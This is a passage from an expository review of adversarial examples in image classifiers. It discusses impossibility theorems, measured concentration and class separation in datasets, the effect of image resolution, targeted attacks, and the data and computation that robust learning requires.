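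This proof does not use volume, and the converse also holds. Given a robust classifier, let each S_k be the set A⁻ for label k. No two of these sets can be within 2ε of each other, because the midpoint between them would then need both labels. So apart from the small shares δ and γ, a robust classifier exists exactly when most of each class lies in sets more than 2ε apart. The required gap cannot be reduced to ε, although Pal and colleagues suggest that a better construction might do so. If two classes are 1.5ε apart, an attacker can move inputs from both to the same midpoint, where any label is wrong for one of them.

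### A class packed into a cap

Pal and colleagues use an example on the sphere to show how the impossibility theorems can fail to apply to such data. Class 1 lies within 0.1 (about six degrees) of a pole P, and its points are equally likely to be at any distance from P up to that limit. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Circles around P get smaller closer to P, so the density of class 1 grows without limit there. V is then infinite, and the theorem guarantees nothing. It would also guarantee nothing if class 1 were spread evenly over the cap around P. With n = 3,072, the cap covers about 10⁻³⁰⁷⁵ of the sphere, so V would be about 10³⁰⁷⁵.

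Pal and colleagues place the classifier's boundary at the edge of the cap, which leaves a share ε/0.1 of class 1 open to attack, or half the class at ε = 0.05. They obtain a more robust classifier by packing class 2 around the opposite pole. Moving the boundary is enough, however, because nearly all of class 2 already lies close to the equator, about 1.57 from P. With the boundary 0.8 from P and n = 3,072, practically no point of either class has an adversarial example within 0.5. When the classes are spread out, nearly every point has one within 0.05.

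The share of inputs open to attack can be small even when the sets containing the two classes cross. In another example, the inputs fill a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1. Class 1 lies in a thin slab where the first coordinate is almost zero, and class 2 lies in a thin slab where the second is almost zero. Few points lie near where the slabs cross, so the share open to attack is at most about 2ε in any dimension. This bound is 2% for ε = 0.01, but it reaches 100% at ε = 0.5 and guarantees nothing from there upwards.

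### The missing recipe

These theorems prove that a robust classifier exists but give no general method for finding one. Pal and colleagues argue that pictures of cats and dogs are probably well separated, since a small change does not turn one into the other, but they add that the two sets may be too complex for any network to feasibly learn. Whether real classes are localized or separated must be measured. *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for robustness, but it can be checked only for a classifier one already has, on a finite dataset.

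Pal and colleagues built a classifier for the special case where each class lies near a low-dimensional flat surface. It selects a few training images from which it can approximately rebuild the input, and takes the majority label among them. They prove that the selection stays the same throughout a many-sided region around the input, which includes some large changes to the input. On handwritten digits the classifier was right about 97% of the time. It kept that accuracy under attacks confined to its certified regions, while the same attacks pushed a rival method below chance. Confining the attacks this way favours their method, and a black-box attack without that restriction fooled it. Real photographs may not lie near flat surfaces.

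In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier work offers no practical way to find the sets or check that they are separated. Their theorems cover classes with Gaussian distributions, for which the sets are ellipsoids computed from each class's mean and spread. To apply this to real images, they use a pretrained network to turn each image into a shorter list of numbers, fit a Gaussian to the lists from each class, and choose the class that fits best. The gap between the best and second-best fits determines how large a change to the list the classification can withstand.

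Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that 78.2% of CIFAR-10 images are certified against changes of ℓ2 length 0.5, which is about two of the 255 steps per value if spread evenly over the image. But translating a certificate from the list back to pixels requires an upper limit on how far the network can stretch a small change, and they only estimate that limit from samples. If the network stretches some change further than the estimate, the certificate is wrong. The classes are also only approximately Gaussian, so the theorem subtracts √(KL/2) from the guaranteed accuracy, where KL is the relative entropy between the real distribution and the fitted one. A relative entropy of 0.02 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by ten percentage points.

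### When the true class changes too

Bastounis and colleagues introduce the geometry with the example of classifying points on a sphere as northern or southern. Because nearly all points on a high-dimensional sphere lie close to the equator, they conclude that even the true classifier is "vulnerable".

But a point that crosses the equator belongs to the other class, so a classifier that changes its answer there is correct. This raises the question of which theorems still hold if only real errors count.

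The theorems of Shafahi and colleagues, of Dai and Gifford, and of Fawzi and colleagues do not require an attack to leave the true class unchanged. They hold even for a perfect classifier, whose output changes only when the true class does. Each bound depends on the data and the perturbation budget, and is the same for every classifier that meets the theorem's size condition. If small changes hardly ever alter the true class, then the true labelling is itself a robust classifier, so the bound must be close to zero and guarantees almost nothing about any other classifier. These theorems therefore have force only if they count changes to the true class as attacks.

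The results of Gilmer and colleagues still hold in full, because their altered points stay on the inner sphere and keep their class. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues also holds, because it counts an altered input as adversarial only if the classifier gets it wrong. For example, a classifier whose boundary between the hemispheres is tilted 1.8 degrees from the true one misclassifies 1% of points, and in high dimension nearly every other point lies close to one of these errors. Dohmatob's ℓ2 bound still holds if the classes do not overlap, because the misclassified inputs in his proof come from the class's own distribution. All of these results require a classifier that already makes some errors on unaltered inputs.

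The two-ball model of Sutton and colleagues is more open to objection. In the example with centres 0.1 apart, moving any sample of one class by 0.1 along the line between the centres turns it into an ordinary sample of the other, so no classifier could or should be robust to that change.

The objection does not carry over to experiments such as the panda, where the true class stays the same.

### Distance in pixels and difference to the eye

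People do not judge pictures by ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) calls norm-based budgets "imperfect proxies for human perception" and treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry rather than proof that robustness is impossible for real images.

A change that is small in ℓ2 distance can still be conspicuous. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate ℓ2 attacks with a distance limit of 10. In a 224-pixel colour image, an attacker can reach that limit by shifting every value by about seven of the 255 steps, or by turning 33 pixels from black to white. In a screenshot, changing 33 pixels is enough to erase a minus sign, which changes the correct reading of the screen. The same change can also be more visible in one part of a picture than another. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked a photograph of an ox under an ℓ∞ limit, the network labelled it "traffic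 light", but the changes visibly spoiled the smooth sky. An attack that altered only a few pixels could hide its changes in the grass.

Two pictures can look almost alike even when they are far apart in ℓ2 distance. Brightening every value by 0.1 moves a picture a distance of 39, more than three times as far as shifting every value by 8/255, but a picture of an ox still shows an ox.

These mismatches matter for an impossibility theorem only if the budget is large enough to include changes that people could notice, because the adversarial example that the theorem guarantees might then be noticeable. A robustness guarantee is limited even when the budget is small, because it covers only changes within the budget. An attacker can use any change that people overlook or ignore, including many far outside the budget.

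A better measure of distance may not solve the problem. Pal and colleagues repeated their digit experiment on CIFAR-10, measuring distances between network features instead of pixels. Researchers had trained one set of features to match human judgements of similarity. A second set matched those judgements less well but lay closer to the flat surfaces that the method needs, and it gave higher accuracy. Both sets come from neural networks, and Pal and colleagues leave open whether a tiny change to the pixels could move the features a long way. If it could, the new distance would have the same weakness as the classifiers it is meant to protect.

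### A classifier that may decline to answer

The theorems require a label for every possible input, including the random noise that makes up most of the cube. A classifier that can answer "don't know" can reserve its other labels for a small region around real images. Shafahi and colleagues accept that this can prevent adversarial examples that get a wrong label, but they point out that an attacker can still push images into the "don't know" region. In their proof, "don't know" is a label like any other, so if a class is spread out, nearly all its inputs lie close to a refusal or a wrong answer.

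For spread-out data, letting the classifier refuse to answer near its decision boundary is also worse than leaving it open to attack. In the hemisphere task, suppose the classifier refuses to answer in a belt around the equator wide enough that no move of 0.05 can turn "north" into "south". With n = 150,528, fewer than one point in 10²¹ lies outside the belt, so the classifier almost never answers, even when nobody is attacking it.

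Refusals cause far fewer problems when the classes are well separated. The classifier in the second theorem of Pal and colleagues needs labels only near the sets S_k, and they give the rest of the space label 1 just to complete the definition. Refusing to label inputs there would affect few ordinary inputs and catch many changes that exceed the budget. An attacker could still force refusals with such changes, and the harm depends on the task. A photo-sorting program can leave a picture for a person to check, but a driverless car that stops in fast traffic may cause a crash.

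### Data on a thin surface

Natural images may lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room. Such a surface has no volume, so a class on it has no finite density, and the cube theorem does not apply. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to every pixel thickens the surface. The thickened class has a volume and a finite density, so the theorem applies to it. Attackers often take a similar step, making a small random change before they follow the gradient.

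The reply restores the theorem's premise but rarely gives a useful bound. Suppose that d of an image's n values vary freely between 0 and 1 and the rest are fixed. Adding noise of up to ±8/255 spreads each fixed value over an interval of width 16/255, so the density U is about (255/16)^(n−d). For a 224 × 224 colour image and an attack that can change each value by up to a further 8/255, the bound becomes vacuous when U passes 10²⁰⁴. This happens once 170 of the 150,528 values are fixed. Thickening therefore helps only if the surface has nearly as many dimensions as the image has values.

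A better reply is that some theorems don't assume the data have a density. Fawzi and colleagues work with the random numbers used to generate an image, and Dohmatob's inequality can hold on the surface where the data lie.

### Examples that exist but are hard to find

Bastounis and colleagues report in a survey table that none of the theorems of Shafahi, Gilmer and Fawzi and their colleagues comes with a method for computing the attack. They report that the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues and the model of Sutton and colleagues do, but these make stronger assumptions about the classifier. Shafahi and colleagues accept that an adversarial example might exist but be too hard to find in practice, for instance because the classifier's output is flat around an image, leaving the attacker no gradient to follow.

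Past defences give little reason to rely on this. Shafahi and colleagues list seven defences presented at one conference in 2018, including image compression and random changes to the input, and report that new attacks broke them all. A defence that today's attackers find hard to break also offers much weaker protection than one with a proof that no efficient attack exists.

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed". They argue that every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but that the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. They still suspect that for complex images the limits are "far worse than our intuition tells us".

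## Measurements on real images and the effect of resolution

Researchers have tested the theorems' assumptions on samples of real images and found that the standard test images are far less concentrated than the theorems require. Networks trained on larger images nevertheless fail after smaller changes to each pixel, which raises the question of whether resolution itself causes this.

### How fast a region of errors grows

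An attacker with budget ε can cause an error on any input in the ε-expansion of the region that a classifier already gets wrong. Regions of the same size can grow at very different rates, and the slowest possible growth sets a limit for all classifiers:

h(α, ε) = the smallest probability of an ε-expansion, among all regions with probability at least α.

A classifier with an error rate of α or more can have a robust accuracy of at most 1 − h(α, ε). The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes this ceiling as the best robustness any classifier can achieve on a dataset. This description is slightly too strong, because the ceiling does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

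In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for slow-growing regions in CIFAR-10 and the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. For ℓ∞ changes, they grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They counted how many test images fell inside the region before and after expansion. On CIFAR-10, a region containing 5.94% of the test images grew to contain 18.13% at a budget of 8/255. On MNIST, a region containing 1.15% grew to contain 7.24% at the much larger budget of 0.3.

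To compare these figures with real networks, they matched the region's size to the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 the region grew to 29.21%, but attacks made the network fail on 52.96% of images. On MNIST the two figures were much closer, at 8.28% and 10.70%.

Other regions may grow more slowly than those the search finds, so apart from sampling error, its estimate of the damage that concentration forces on a classifier may be too high but not too low. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found slower-growing regions by taking everything on one side of a flat cut. Such regions are optimal for some Gaussian data, and a simple formula gives an image's distance from the cut. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they raised the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy from about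 82% to above 93%, and concluded that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples in these datasets.

The gap between the measurements and the theorems is even larger for ℓ2 changes. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region containing 5.14% of CIFAR-10 images that grew to contain only 5.83% when expanded by an ℓ2 distance of 0.49. If images were spread evenly over the cube, every region of that size would grow to at least 34%, by the isoperimetric inequality that Shafahi and colleagues used.

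Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that these searches ignore the labels. In their example, there are two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The slowest-growing region is the outer edge of one cluster, where points are farthest from the other class. A classifier that erred only there would be unusually robust, but no ordinary training method would produce it, because those points are the easiest to classify.

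Zhang and Evans therefore looked for regions of ambiguous images, using a dataset in which many people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's uncertainty score is 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. It is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. The score averaged below 0.1 across all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 across the images that leading robust networks misclassified. When they required regions to have an average score of at least 0.17, the ceiling for a classifier with an 8% error rate fell from about 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%.

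The 82% figure applies only to classifiers that tend to err on ambiguous images, as those networks did. Ambiguity also leaves many failures unexplained. More than 80% of the test images have a score below 0.1, yet one adversarially trained network that Zhang and Evans examined failed under attack on 40.5% of all test images, so at least half of its failures were on images whose labels people largely agreed on.

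These searches identify a set of errors that would be hard to exploit. They do not produce a robust classifier, and finding a classifier that makes exactly those errors may be infeasible.

### How far apart the classes lie

Even a classifier that makes no errors on unmodified images can be attacked if images of different classes lie close together. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses this fact to derive a limit on how robust any classifier can be. If an image of a cat and an image of a horse are at most 2ε apart, an attacker who can move each image by up to ε can move both to their midpoint, so every classifier fails on at least one of them.

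Take k images of each class and pair up as many cats and horses as possible, using only pairs at most 2ε apart and each image only once. If there are M pairs, every classifier fails under attack on at least M of the 2k images. For whole distributions, the result is

smallest possible error = ½(1 − C),

where C is the lowest cost of moving the probability of one class onto the other, if moves of up to 2ε are free and longer ones cost 1 per unit of probability. For the sample, C = 1 − M/k. Some classifier attains this error exactly. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, extended the lower bound to arbitrary sets of allowed changes.

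Bhagoji and colleagues computed the limit for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), using 2,000 training images from each of two classes. Under ℓ2 attacks, adversarially trained networks made more errors than the limit required, and the gap widened as the attack budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging beyond a budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on MNIST. Yet an attacker would need a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST to reduce every possible classifier to guessing, so by this measure the photographs are easier to tell apart robustly than the digits. For ℓ∞ attacks of the usual size, the limit is practically zero, so it does not rule out robust classification.

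*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) directly measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
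|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures exclude a few exceptions. In SVHN, for instance, Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 images because one picture appears twice with different labels and another is mostly noise. All the remaining distances are more than twice the budget. As in the theorem of Pal and colleagues, a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest class would withstand any attack within that budget on these images.

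### What a sample of images can miss

Large distances between sampled images from different classes are weak evidence that the classes themselves are far apart. Suppose 32×32-pixel colour images of pure static, with each of the 3,072 values equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, were divided into two classes. An image is "bright" if its values add up to more than half the maximum possible total, and "dark" otherwise. In a sample of 50,000 such images, the closest bright and dark images would be about 0.92 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so the two classes would look better separated than any in the table.

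In fact, almost every one of these images is close to the other class. The total brightness has a standard deviation of 16, and shifting every value by 8/255 changes it by about 96, which is enough to turn practically any dark image into a bright one. The sample does not show this because it contains almost none of the images that could occur nearby. The pairing method has the same problem. In samples of 2,000 images per class, the closest pairs would be about 21 apart in the ℓ2 norm, so the estimated limit would be zero for any budget up to about 10, even though a typical image would need a change of only about 0.2 to cross the border.

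Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They expect high robust accuracy on the existing test sets because near-identical images with different labels are too rare to appear in them. Extending the conclusion to all images requires assuming that the sample is representative.

Estimates of how error regions grow suffer less from this problem. They depend on how many images fall inside a simple region, which a sample can measure well. The distance between two classes is harder to estimate because it depends on the closest images that could ever occur. The search can still overfit its training images. In the CIFAR-10 example above, the expanded region held 13.69% of the training images but 18.13% of the test images, so Mahloujifar and colleagues report the test figure.

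### Images fill a tiny part of the cube

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are very small, and the earlier studies did not follow the same pictures across resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did so in June 2026 with three datasets, shrinking large originals to several sizes:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
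- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

They first asked whether each class is localized, that is, packed into a tiny part of the cube. For each class, they drew a box just large enough to contain all its images. They aligned the box with the class's principal components, the directions along which its images vary most, then next most, and so on. From the volume of the box they computed

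λ = −ln(volume)/n,

so the volume equals exp(−λn). At 32 by 32 pixels, the average λ for VegSeed was 0.80, which corresponds to 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube. At 96 by 96 pixels, it was 2.91. Over the same range, the average rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

The maximum density U of a class in such a box is at least exp(λn). With that value, the lower bound in the cube theorem becomes

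1 − exp(λn − πε²)/(2πε).

For λ = 0.80 and n = 3,072, λn is 2,458, and the formula stays below zero until ε reaches about 28. Two random points in the cube are typically only 22.6 apart, so the theorem guarantees nothing until the attacker can make changes larger than the difference between two unrelated images of static. At 96 by 96 pixels and λ = 2.91, the formula stays below zero until the MSE reaches about 0.93. The largest possible MSE is 1, the result of turning an all-black image white.

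The estimates of λ have several weaknesses. The box calculation needs more images than dimensions, but a VegSeed class has only 300 photographs and a 96×96-pixel image has 27,648 values. The researchers produced at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals, which they describe as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. New photographs could easily fall outside the box, which would make the true volume larger than the estimate.

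Part of the rise in λ with resolution may also be an artefact of the sample size. When there are barely more images than dimensions, the variation measured in some directions is too small. With 30,000 independent images of pure noise, this effect alone would raise λ by about 0.37 between 32 and 96 pixels. The effect could be larger here because the images are altered copies of a few hundred photographs, and so are far from independent.

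Even allowing for these problems, the cube theorem gives no useful guarantee. At an MSE of 10⁻⁴, typical of the larger changes in the experiments, λ would have to be more than a thousand times smaller than estimated for the theorem to guarantee anything.

A small box around each class also does not mean the classes are far apart. Boxes around random samples of the whole dataset were nearly as small, with a λ of 2.31 for VegSeed and 2.46 for ResynthDB at 96 pixels. Most of the localization therefore comes from features all the pictures share, such as neighbouring pixels being similar.

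### Larger images fail after smaller changes per pixel

Because the theorem did not settle the question, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 trained networks, one for each combination of four designs, four treatments, four resolutions and three datasets. Three designs were standard image-recognition networks: MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50. The fourth added a small classifier to the part of CLIP that processes images. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures and their captions. The treatments were ordinary training, adversarial training, compressing each image before classification, and removing noise from it. The images measured 64, 128, 256 or 400 pixels a side, so n ranged from 12,288 to 480,000.

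The attack followed the gradient in small steps until the label changed. For each network, the researchers recorded the MSE that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the result for the most robust network at each resolution, with the MSE in millionths. Multiplying the MSE by n and taking the square root gives the ℓ2 length.

| Dataset | Measure | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
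|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | MSE (millionths) | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| VegSeed | ℓ2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | MSE (millionths) | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
| Food-30 | ℓ2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | MSE (millionths) | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| ResynthDB | ℓ2 length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Larger images were easier to attack as measured by MSE but harder as measured by ℓ2 length. From 64 to 400 pixels, the MSE needed to fool a network fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 23 on ResynthDB, while the ℓ2 length of the change rose on all three datasets. On Food-30, the most robust network at every resolution was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The MSE needed to fool it fell from 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.68 × 10⁻⁵, so a typical pixel value had to change by 1.9 of the 255 steps instead of 4.5. The ℓ2 length rose from about 2.0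 to 5.2.

Between 64 and 400 pixels, n grows by a factor of 39, so the ℓ2 length falls only if the MSE falls by a larger factor. Several networks on ResynthDB met this condition and so became more fragile by both measures. For the adversarially trained MobileNet, the MSE fell by a factor of 342 and the ℓ2 length fell from 0.93 to 0.32.

MSE is probably closer to what a person would notice if every version of a picture is displayed at the same size, since it reflects how much a typical point changes. It is still imperfect because fine noise becomes harder to see as pixels shrink. Some of the changes are also too small to store in an ordinary image file, which records only whole steps. On ResynthDB at 400 pixels, an MSE of 5.3 × 10⁻⁸, an average shift of about 0.06 steps, was enough for a successful attack on an ordinary ResNet-50. In an ordinary image file, an attacker with that MSE could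 change only about one value in 300, by one step.

The adversarial training may have favoured the small images. The attack used in training took at most 200 steps of size 0.01 and stopped as soon as the network made a mistake. If 0.01 is the ℓ2 length of a step, as is usual for this attack, the total change to an image could not exceed 2. That corresponds to an MSE of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels but only 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ at 400, so the networks for large images trained against much weaker attacks, as measured by MSE. Adversarial training cannot be the whole explanation, because the MSE also fell by a factor of 8 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on Food-30.

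The size of the network's own input does not fully explain the trend either. A first step resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels for the CLIP networks, but their tolerated MSE on Food-30 still fell from 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.6 × 10⁻⁶. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes mainly from geometry, the images or the networks.

### Forcing a particular wrong answer

Many attackers want a specific wrong answer, such as a "stop" sign that a car reads as "speed limit". This is called a targeted attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to such attacks. Let V₀ be a volume that every label's region at least reaches, whatever the resolution. With probability at least

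1 − U·exp(−πε²),

a random image of a class either already has the target label or can get it through a change of ℓ2 length at most

ε + √(ln(1/V₀)/π).

The second term is the extra distance needed when the attacker chooses the label. Expanding the target region by that distance makes it fill about half the cube, and the argument for untargeted attacks then applies. With 1,000 labels of equal volume, the extra distance is about 1.5 at any resolution, so it adds less to the MSE as the number of pixels grows.

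Like the original theorem, this one guarantees nothing for classes as localized as those in the three datasets. Its assumption about V₀ is also doubtful. The researchers argue that an accurate classifier must give each label a sizeable share of the cube, but real images fill so little of the cube that a classifier could label them all correctly while giving nearly all random noise the same label.

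The experiments do show that choosing the label adds fairly little to the difficulty of an attack. On VegSeed, a targeted attack needed 3.8 times the MSE of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400, averaged over target labels. For the hardest target label, the ratio fell from 6.3 to 3.2. On Food-30, the average ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB, it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels but rose to 3.9 at 400, which the researchers attribute to numerical error in comparing such tiny changes. They found no pair of original and target labels for which the attack was practically impossible.

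The researchers see the falling ratios as agreeing with their theorem, but the ratios support it only weakly. For 30 labels of equal volume, the theorem allows for an extra length of about 1.0 at every resolution, but on Food-30 the extra length rose from 1.7 to 3.2.

### Does higher resolution have to make images fragile?

Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by replacing each pixel of an MNIST image with a block of b × b identical pixels, which multiplies n by b² without adding information. Networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool as the images grew, but the researchers proved that the best possible robustness does not get worse. If every classifier for the original digits can be fooled by changes of ℓ2 length ε on some share of images, then every classifier for the enlarged digits can be fooled by changes of length bε on the same share, and the reverse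 also holds. The two changes have the same MSE because squared length and n both grow by a factor of b².

Adversarially trained networks followed this rule. Each time the side of the image doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, the ℓ2 length of the perturbations they could withstand roughly doubled too. The ordinary networks were therefore fragile because of how they were trained, not because of the size of the images.

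One half of the proof works for any images, including photographs with real detail. Let A(x) be the small image made by replacing each b × b block of a large image x with its average, separately for each colour. Any classifier g for small images then gives a classifier for large images, which assigns x the label g(A(x)).

1. An attacker adds a change δ with an MSE of γ. The small image becomes A(x) + A(δ), because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.
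2. In each block, the square of the average change is at most the average of the squared changes. The MSE of A(δ) is therefore at most γ.
3. If g keeps its label under every change to A(x) with an MSE of up to γ, the combined classifier keeps its label under every change to x with an MSE of up to γ.

Averaging blocks before classifying therefore never lowers the tolerated MSE. It never lowers the tolerated ℓ∞ budget either, since an average of changes no larger than ε is itself no larger than ε. The tolerated ℓ2 length becomes at least b times as large. At any MSE, the best achievable robust accuracy on large images is at least as high as on their block-averaged versions, so higher resolution alone cannot force a classifier to be more fragile.

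This does not contradict the cube theorem, under which robustness at a fixed MSE disappears as n grows if the density of a class stays bounded. Images spread evenly through the cube are static. Averaging large blocks of static gives nearly uniform grey, so g has almost nothing to classify, while photographs keep most of their content when averaged.

On VegSeed, the best network for 128-pixel images failed at an MSE of 1.00 × 10⁻⁴, and the best one for 64-pixel images at 6.67 × 10⁻⁴. Averaging 2 × 2 blocks of a 128-pixel image and passing the result to the 64-pixel network should therefore tolerate nearly seven times the MSE that the best 128-pixel network does. The figure is approximate because the researchers shrank their images by interpolation, which can differ slightly from block averaging.

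Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the complexity of images matters more than their dimension. CIFAR-10 images and digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have almost the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136), but networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suspect that the best possible robustness is also lower for CIFAR-10, but the measurements above give little support for this. The estimated ceilings on robustness for CIFAR-10 are well above what networks achieve, and the two CIFAR-10 classes that Bhagoji and colleagues compared were farther apart than the two digit classes, although distances in a sample can be misleading.

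Averaging reduces accuracy when the answer depends on fine detail. The combined classifier can be no more accurate than g, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that networks for smaller images were usually less accurate on unaltered pictures. If two classes differ only in a pattern within the blocks, such as a fine checkerboard and plain grey of the same brightness, averaging makes them identical and the classifier can only guess. Telling image generators apart may depend on such patterns, and averaging can make small print on a screen unreadable. A classifier that needs this detail must respond to small, local differences between pixels, which an attacker can imitate with small changes.

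## Theorems about learning: data, computation, model size and training

Even if a robust classifier for photographs exists, training might not find it if there are too few examples, the search takes too long, the network is too small or the training method favours fragile solutions. Theorists have proved results about each of these obstacles, mostly on artificial tasks where they can check that a robust classifier exists and calculate what learning one requires.

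### How many examples robust learning takes

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary and robust learning on two overlapping clouds of points. An input with label y (+1 or −1) is y·θ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each value. The vector θ is the centre of class +1, and the learner has to estimate its values, which have a typical size of 1, from examples. The noise grows with the input dimension n as σ = c·n^(1/4), where c is a small constant. At that noise level, the learner can reach 99% accuracy from a single example by multiplying it by its label and using the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

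With n = 150,528 and c = 0.6, the noise in each value is about 12 times the signal, yet the one-example classifier errs on only about 0.3% of new inputs, because weak agreement adds up over all the values. But its weights are mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit every one of them. Shifting each value by 0.25, a quarter of the signal, makes the classifier err almost every time. Averaging 12 examples reduces the noise in the weights enough to bring the error under this attack below 1%.

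In general, averaging N examples works once N reaches about ε²√n, up to a constant, for budgets ε of at most 1/4. No other method can do much better. If N is below a constant times

ε²·√n / log n,

every learning algorithm has an expected error under attack of nearly 1/2, which is what a classifier gets by giving every input the same label. The proof uses one attack per class. With so few noisy examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is smaller than ε in every value, so the attacker can subtract y times that estimate from the input. Given everything the learner has seen, the part of θ that remains is as likely to point one way as the other. The attacked inputs of the two classes therefore look the same.

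At a fixed ε, going from a 32×32 to a 224×224 colour image multiplies the requirement by about seven. But the factor √n comes from the noise, whose variance is c²√n. If the noise in each value stayed the same as n grew, the requirement would not grow. The theorem therefore describes tasks in which each value becomes less informative as the dimension grows, and adding pixels to a camera does not necessarily create such a task. The lower bound is also weak at realistic sizes. In the example above it rules out nothing, because its proof works only for N below 0.4.

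The number of examples needed for robust training also depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second task, every value is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more than half the time, as in Nakkiran's toy task. Linear classifiers again need more examples as n grows, but a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 needs only one example. Most pixels in MNIST images are black or white, and adding a rounding step sharply reduced the number of images needed for robust training.

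CIFAR-10 looked more like the first task. An adversarially trained network withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images, although it classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly.

The extra examples do not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into an accuracy part and a stability part. One can measure stability without labels by checking whether an attack changes the classifier's answer. With enough unlabelled data, robust learning in the Gaussian task becomes almost as easy as ordinary learning.

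However, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs somewhat, and extra examples can make this drop larger before they make it smaller. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved this for Gaussian and binary tasks in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*.

Bubeck and colleagues doubt that data is the main obstacle. Suppose a learner has a list of K candidate classifiers, and one of them is robust. The learner tests every candidate on attacked examples and keeps the best. The chance that a bad candidate looks good by luck falls exponentially with the number of examples, so the learner needs a number of examples proportional to log K. For 2ⁿ candidates, that number is proportional to n, although testing so many candidates one by one is infeasible. A similar argument covers images from a neural generator, where the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion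 to the generator's number of weights times its number of layers. That is modest by the standards of theory, but for a generator with a billion weights it could exceed the size of any dataset discussed here.

### When the search takes too long

Bubeck and colleagues built a task in which that search is the only difficulty. They hide the difference between two classes in k secret directions out of n. Along every other direction, both classes follow the same bell curve. Along each secret direction, the first class clusters around m points, and the second around m + 1 points that alternate with them. The points are the roots of two consecutive Hermite polynomials, so both distributions match the bell curve in mean, variance and all further moments up to the m-th. Neighbouring clusters from the two classes are at least about 1/√m apart. Over k directions, these gaps add up to an ℓ2 distance of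 about √(k/m), so anyone who knows the directions can classify robustly.

An algorithm in the statistical-query model learns only by choosing functions of the input and label and receiving each function's average over the data, with a small error. Stochastic gradient descent and most other common methods fit this description. In the hidden-direction task, almost any average is nearly the same as it would be for a plain bell curve, whichever directions are secret. Each query therefore rules out only a tiny fraction of the possible directions, so the algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

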